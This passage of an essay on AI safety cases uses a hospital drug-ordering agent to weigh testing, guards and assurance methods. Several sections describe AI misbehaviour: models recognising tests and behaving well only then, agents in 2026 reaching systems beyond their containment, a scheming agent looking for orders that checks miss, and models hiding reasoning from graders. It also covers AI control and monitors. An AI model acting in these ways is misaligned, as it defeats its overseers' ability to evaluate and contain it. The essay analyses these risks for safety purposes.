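Engineers can specify the dose limit, the order form and the agent's permissions, but for the model itself they can specify only a version number and a prompt. Zietsman rightly argues that people can review a prompt for completeness whatever the model does with it, but even a complete prompt doesn't determine the model's behaviour. Levy and Perl cite work in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20%.

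Testing the agent alone looks easier than verification in aviation. To meet the hospitals' limit with the two existing checks, the agent may produce at most one dangerous draft in 50,000. Engineers would need about 150,000 drafts without a dangerous one to be 95% confident of this, and the hospitals would produce that many in five or six days. The agent could work from real requests while the staff went on ordering as before. Somebody would have to judge every draft, which would take 5,000 hours at two minutes each, and do it again whenever the model changed. Testing the whole system directly against its limit of one dangerous order in 10 million would take three years of orders. The hospitals therefore have to multiply three separate rates, which is valid only if the dose limit really does catch 90% of what the pharmacist misses.

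The safety case has to defend that calculation. A reviewer might doubt that pharmacists will go on catching 95% of dangerous drafts. If 200 pharmacists share the work and one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, each sees about 50 dangerous drafts a year. If the agent improves to one in 50,000, each sees one a year among 50,000 drafts, and few people would stay alert for that. If they caught only 80%, four dangerous orders a year would get through instead of one. The hospitals could test this by mixing known dangerous drafts with the real ones, counting how many the pharmacists catch, and withdrawing any they miss. Telling pharmacists to review every draft would not be enough. Zietsman wants such an instruction to state what the reviewer should check, against what, and what to do if the draft fails.

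The hospitals may also want to drop a costly review that rarely finds anything. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator thezvi expects competition to remove people from the loop once they stop contributing to it. A safety case that relies on the pharmacists should therefore lapse if the hospitals remove them.

### What the dose limit can guard

The dose limit is ordinary software, so engineers can specify, trace and test it with the methods they use for flight software. For a dose of $d$ milligrams and a patient who weighs $w$ kilograms, it might require

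$$d \le k\,w$$

where $k$ is the highest safe dose per kilogram for that drug. The rule blocks an overdose whatever caused it, whether the model misplaced a decimal point or somebody deliberately misled it.

However, the rule depends on the recorded weight. Suppose $k$ is 10 and a child weighs 20 kilograms, but someone has entered 44, the weight in pounds. The agent drafts a dose of 400 milligrams, and the rule accepts it because the limit comes out as 440, although this child should get at most 200. Checking the weight against the child's age, or taking it directly from the scale, would protect the patient better than a more accurate model.

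The rule also passes a normal dose of the wrong drug, an order for the wrong patient, and two products that contain the same ingredient and exceed the safe amount only in combination. It can't check an order that the agent never drafted. The hospitals can add a simple check for each of these, such as an allergy list or a limit on the daily total, but each check covers only a hazard that somebody has listed. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" is necessarily incomplete. If so, the hospitals can't replace the list with one rule that blocks harmful orders.

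Young proposes physical limits that don't depend on the state of the software. For example, a syringe that holds 10 millilitres can't deliver 100, whatever the record contains, but its size doesn't prevent it from being filled with the wrong drug.

The best protection may be to let the agent draft orders but give it no means of releasing them. The hospitals then don't need to estimate how often it releases a dangerous order without approval. Bloomfield and Rushby consider arguments of this type stronger than probabilistic ones. Their example is that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. The argument depends on the design, though, so the hospitals would have to check that the agent had no other route to the dispensing system.

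### Which practices carry over

Hazard analysis applies to general-purpose AI almost unchanged once someone has chosen a use for it. If no one has, analysts still have to decide which harms count. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by researchers at the University of York, notes that one influential AI framework covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If a hundred hospital groups each let 50 dangerous orders through a year, 5,000 patients could be at risk annually without any single event that meets this definition.

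Independent review and incident investigation also transfer, because both depend more on people and records than on how the software works. Investigators of an AI incident may have more to read than a flight recorder would give them, including the reasoning a model wrote before it acted. But a model can take a harmful action without writing anything that would warn a reader.

Staged release applies to AI too, but it has to start earlier. An agent can reach other computers during training if its developer makes a mistake, whereas an aircraft can't hurt anybody until it has been built. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

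The operational design domain needs more adaptation. A car's software can estimate rain and brightness, but a model has no comparable way to tell whether a question comes from a pharmacist or a poisoner. The hospitals can still restrict their agent to certain staff and one type of form. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public gives up most of that control.

Failure-rate targets work for the hospitals because they can count orders. The usual calculation, which multiplies the severity of a harm by its probability, does not work for a model that might cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk, however small the probability. They turn to a British rule that requires the people responsible to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing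 it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This doesn't obviously solve the problem, because no cost would be out of proportion to the benefit of preventing an infinite harm.

Guards have to cope with a main system that may be as capable as they are. Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks in 2024 and found no mention of guards. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI has since added extensive monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The classifiers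 are a real guard, but they are less separate from the model than a dose limit is, because they read the model's own activity.

Other parts of the aviation process have no counterpart in AI yet. Nobody can trace a requirement through a language model to the behaviour that meets it. Feakins and colleagues write that engineers in other industries can derive many of their safety requirements from established standards, but that AI developers mostly can't. There is also no accepted theory for inferring that a model will be safe in a particular use from the tests it has passed.

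### Open-ended tasks, hostile users and recognisable tests

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can list worst-case events for AI like those that nuclear engineers design for. A plant that withstands the worst credible flood should survive lesser ones, but tasks for a language model have no such order. A model that refuses to help with a nerve agent may still give the wrong dose when a parent asks about a common medicine.

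Autopilots have had few hostile users. The worst case was in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately set the autopilot to descend into the Alps and killed everyone on board. Airlines mostly deal with this danger by screening pilots and restricting who can be alone in the cockpit, which an AI company with millions of anonymous users can't do. Those users can also keep rewording a request that was refused. If one rewording in 20 gets a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 rewordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one.

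Safety engineers have less experience here than with accidents. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and that engineers have had difficulty using the same methods for both.

The third problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Conventional software can do this too. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests, but investigators could look for the code that did it. A language model might learn the same behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

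The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability $q$ and then behaves well, but otherwise fails at rate $p$. The measured failure rate is

$$(1-q)\,p$$

If $q$ is 0.99, only about 1,500 of the hospitals' 150,000 test drafts are informative. If none of the drafts is dangerous, the hospitals can be 95% confident only that the agent makes fewer than one dangerous draft in 500. That limit is a hundred times higher than the one in 50,000 they need. If the model recognises every test, more tests don't help.

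The hospitals can largely avoid this by testing on real requests, which contain nothing artificial for the model to recognise. But a developer has to stage the situation to test whether a model would help with an attack, or take over a computer if it could, so the tests for the most serious hazards are the least trustworthy.

### How far developers have gone

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Feakins and colleagues list several of the resulting templates and sketches, some of them written with other organisations. One supports the claim that a model is not capable enough to increase the risk of cyberattacks. Another concerns AI control, an approach in which engineers assume that the model may try to evade its safeguards and test whether those safeguards would still hold. Others deal with misuse and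 with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find mistakes.

The claim that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest of these to understand, but it stops being true as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the highest cyber threshold in its framework. Once a model reaches that threshold, its developer has to argue that its safeguards work.

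Anthropic published its own safety case sketches in 2024. It did not call them full safety cases, which it thought could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, and hoped at best to set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for the safety argument to be made earlier, with developers producing structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

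According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which work must stop. They should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards. Otherwise, training could teach a model to leave suspicious reasoning out of the text while still acting on it. The guidelines cover this stage of training but not deployment, so the hospitals couldn't use them as a safety case for drug orders.

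These measures followed incidents in 2026 in which agents under test or in training reached systems outside the environment meant to contain them. In terms of the eight steps, the developers had wrongly assumed that the system ended at the edge of the test environment, when the agents could also reach the network beyond it and other organisations' computers. Bloomfield and Rushby had warned in 2024 that drawing a system's boundary too narrowly is a cause of failure in complex systems. OpenAI now recommends attacking every service that a model could reach during training, including stored copies of web pages, to find the gaps first.

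OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should not rely on such isolation alone. It now has separate stages for research, employee use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Stopping an agent also takes time. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. By November, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a central control could halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Because the control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, it doesn't depend on each project to shut itself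 down. The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so most of the delay may still come from noticing the problem.

OpenAI also wants competitors to accept common limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably. OpenAI would set the benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text. Perplexity could provide a common scale of capability, but it doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail.

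### Whether proven methods fit

Many safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyberattack template for going straight from evidence to a claim of no risk, without an argument connecting the two. A model may fail 50 hacking exercises because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it poor tools, so the safety case needs to include an argument that poor tools weren't the reason.

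These criticisms are mostly fair, though OpenAI's later attention to training addresses part of the first one. But proven methods may not be enough. A research proposal called "guaranteed safe" AI combines a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby say it takes the critical-systems approach seriously but covers only three of the eight steps, leaving out hazard analysis and requirements validation. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect difficulty applying formal methods to general-purpose networks.

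Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a deeper objection. Safety engineering mostly assumes that a faulty component, such as a worn valve, isn't trying to defeat the protections around it. If the drug-ordering agent were pursuing some goal of its own that required a dangerous order, it could look for one that both the pharmacist and the dose limit would miss. The hospitals' factors of 0.05 and 0.10 would then no longer apply, because they describe mistakes the agent makes without regard to the checks.

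Feakins and colleagues cite research in which a training method reduced scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept what remains as residual risk. That would be reasonable for a valve, which doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. But if the remaining scheming happens mostly in situations that the model recognises as real, test results can't show how large the risk is.

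Safety engineers can reply that they don't need to know a system's goals to limit what it can do, and that security engineers have always planned for intelligent opponents. Work on AI control takes this approach. It seems the right way to treat an agent whose motives nobody can establish, but it assumes testers can find attacks at least as good as the model's. That assumption becomes harder to defend as models improve.

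Other critics distrust safety cases for any technology. Leveson has long argued that people who set out to show a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. The phrase comes from the Nimrod Review, the 2009 report on the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan. They also discuss Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases make developers reason worse. He thinks developers should instead concentrate on gathering evidence and report the risks.

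Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the danger, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. In response, they want doubts, or defeaters, to be written down and dealt with before a case is finished. They also want reviewers to ask whether the evidence would support the opposite conclusion just as well. Suppose reviewers think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises their confidence that the model is safe to 95%. If an unsafe model would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it to only about 51%. A developer who reported the pass without the doubt that an unsafe model might recognise the test would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

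A list of risks, which Greenblatt prefers, would also allow for such doubts and put less pressure on its writers to reach a favourable conclusion. But somebody still has to decide whether to train or release the model, and a safety case makes the reasons for that decision easier to challenge.

Recording doubts works only if the people who have them are free to write them down. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's guidelines several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case for a training run, and any one of them can veto it. OpenAI also wants the performance reviews of managers in charge of a run to cover its safety case. These powers are useful, but every reviewer works for the company that wants to train the model, whereas an aircraft maker also has to satisfy a regulator.
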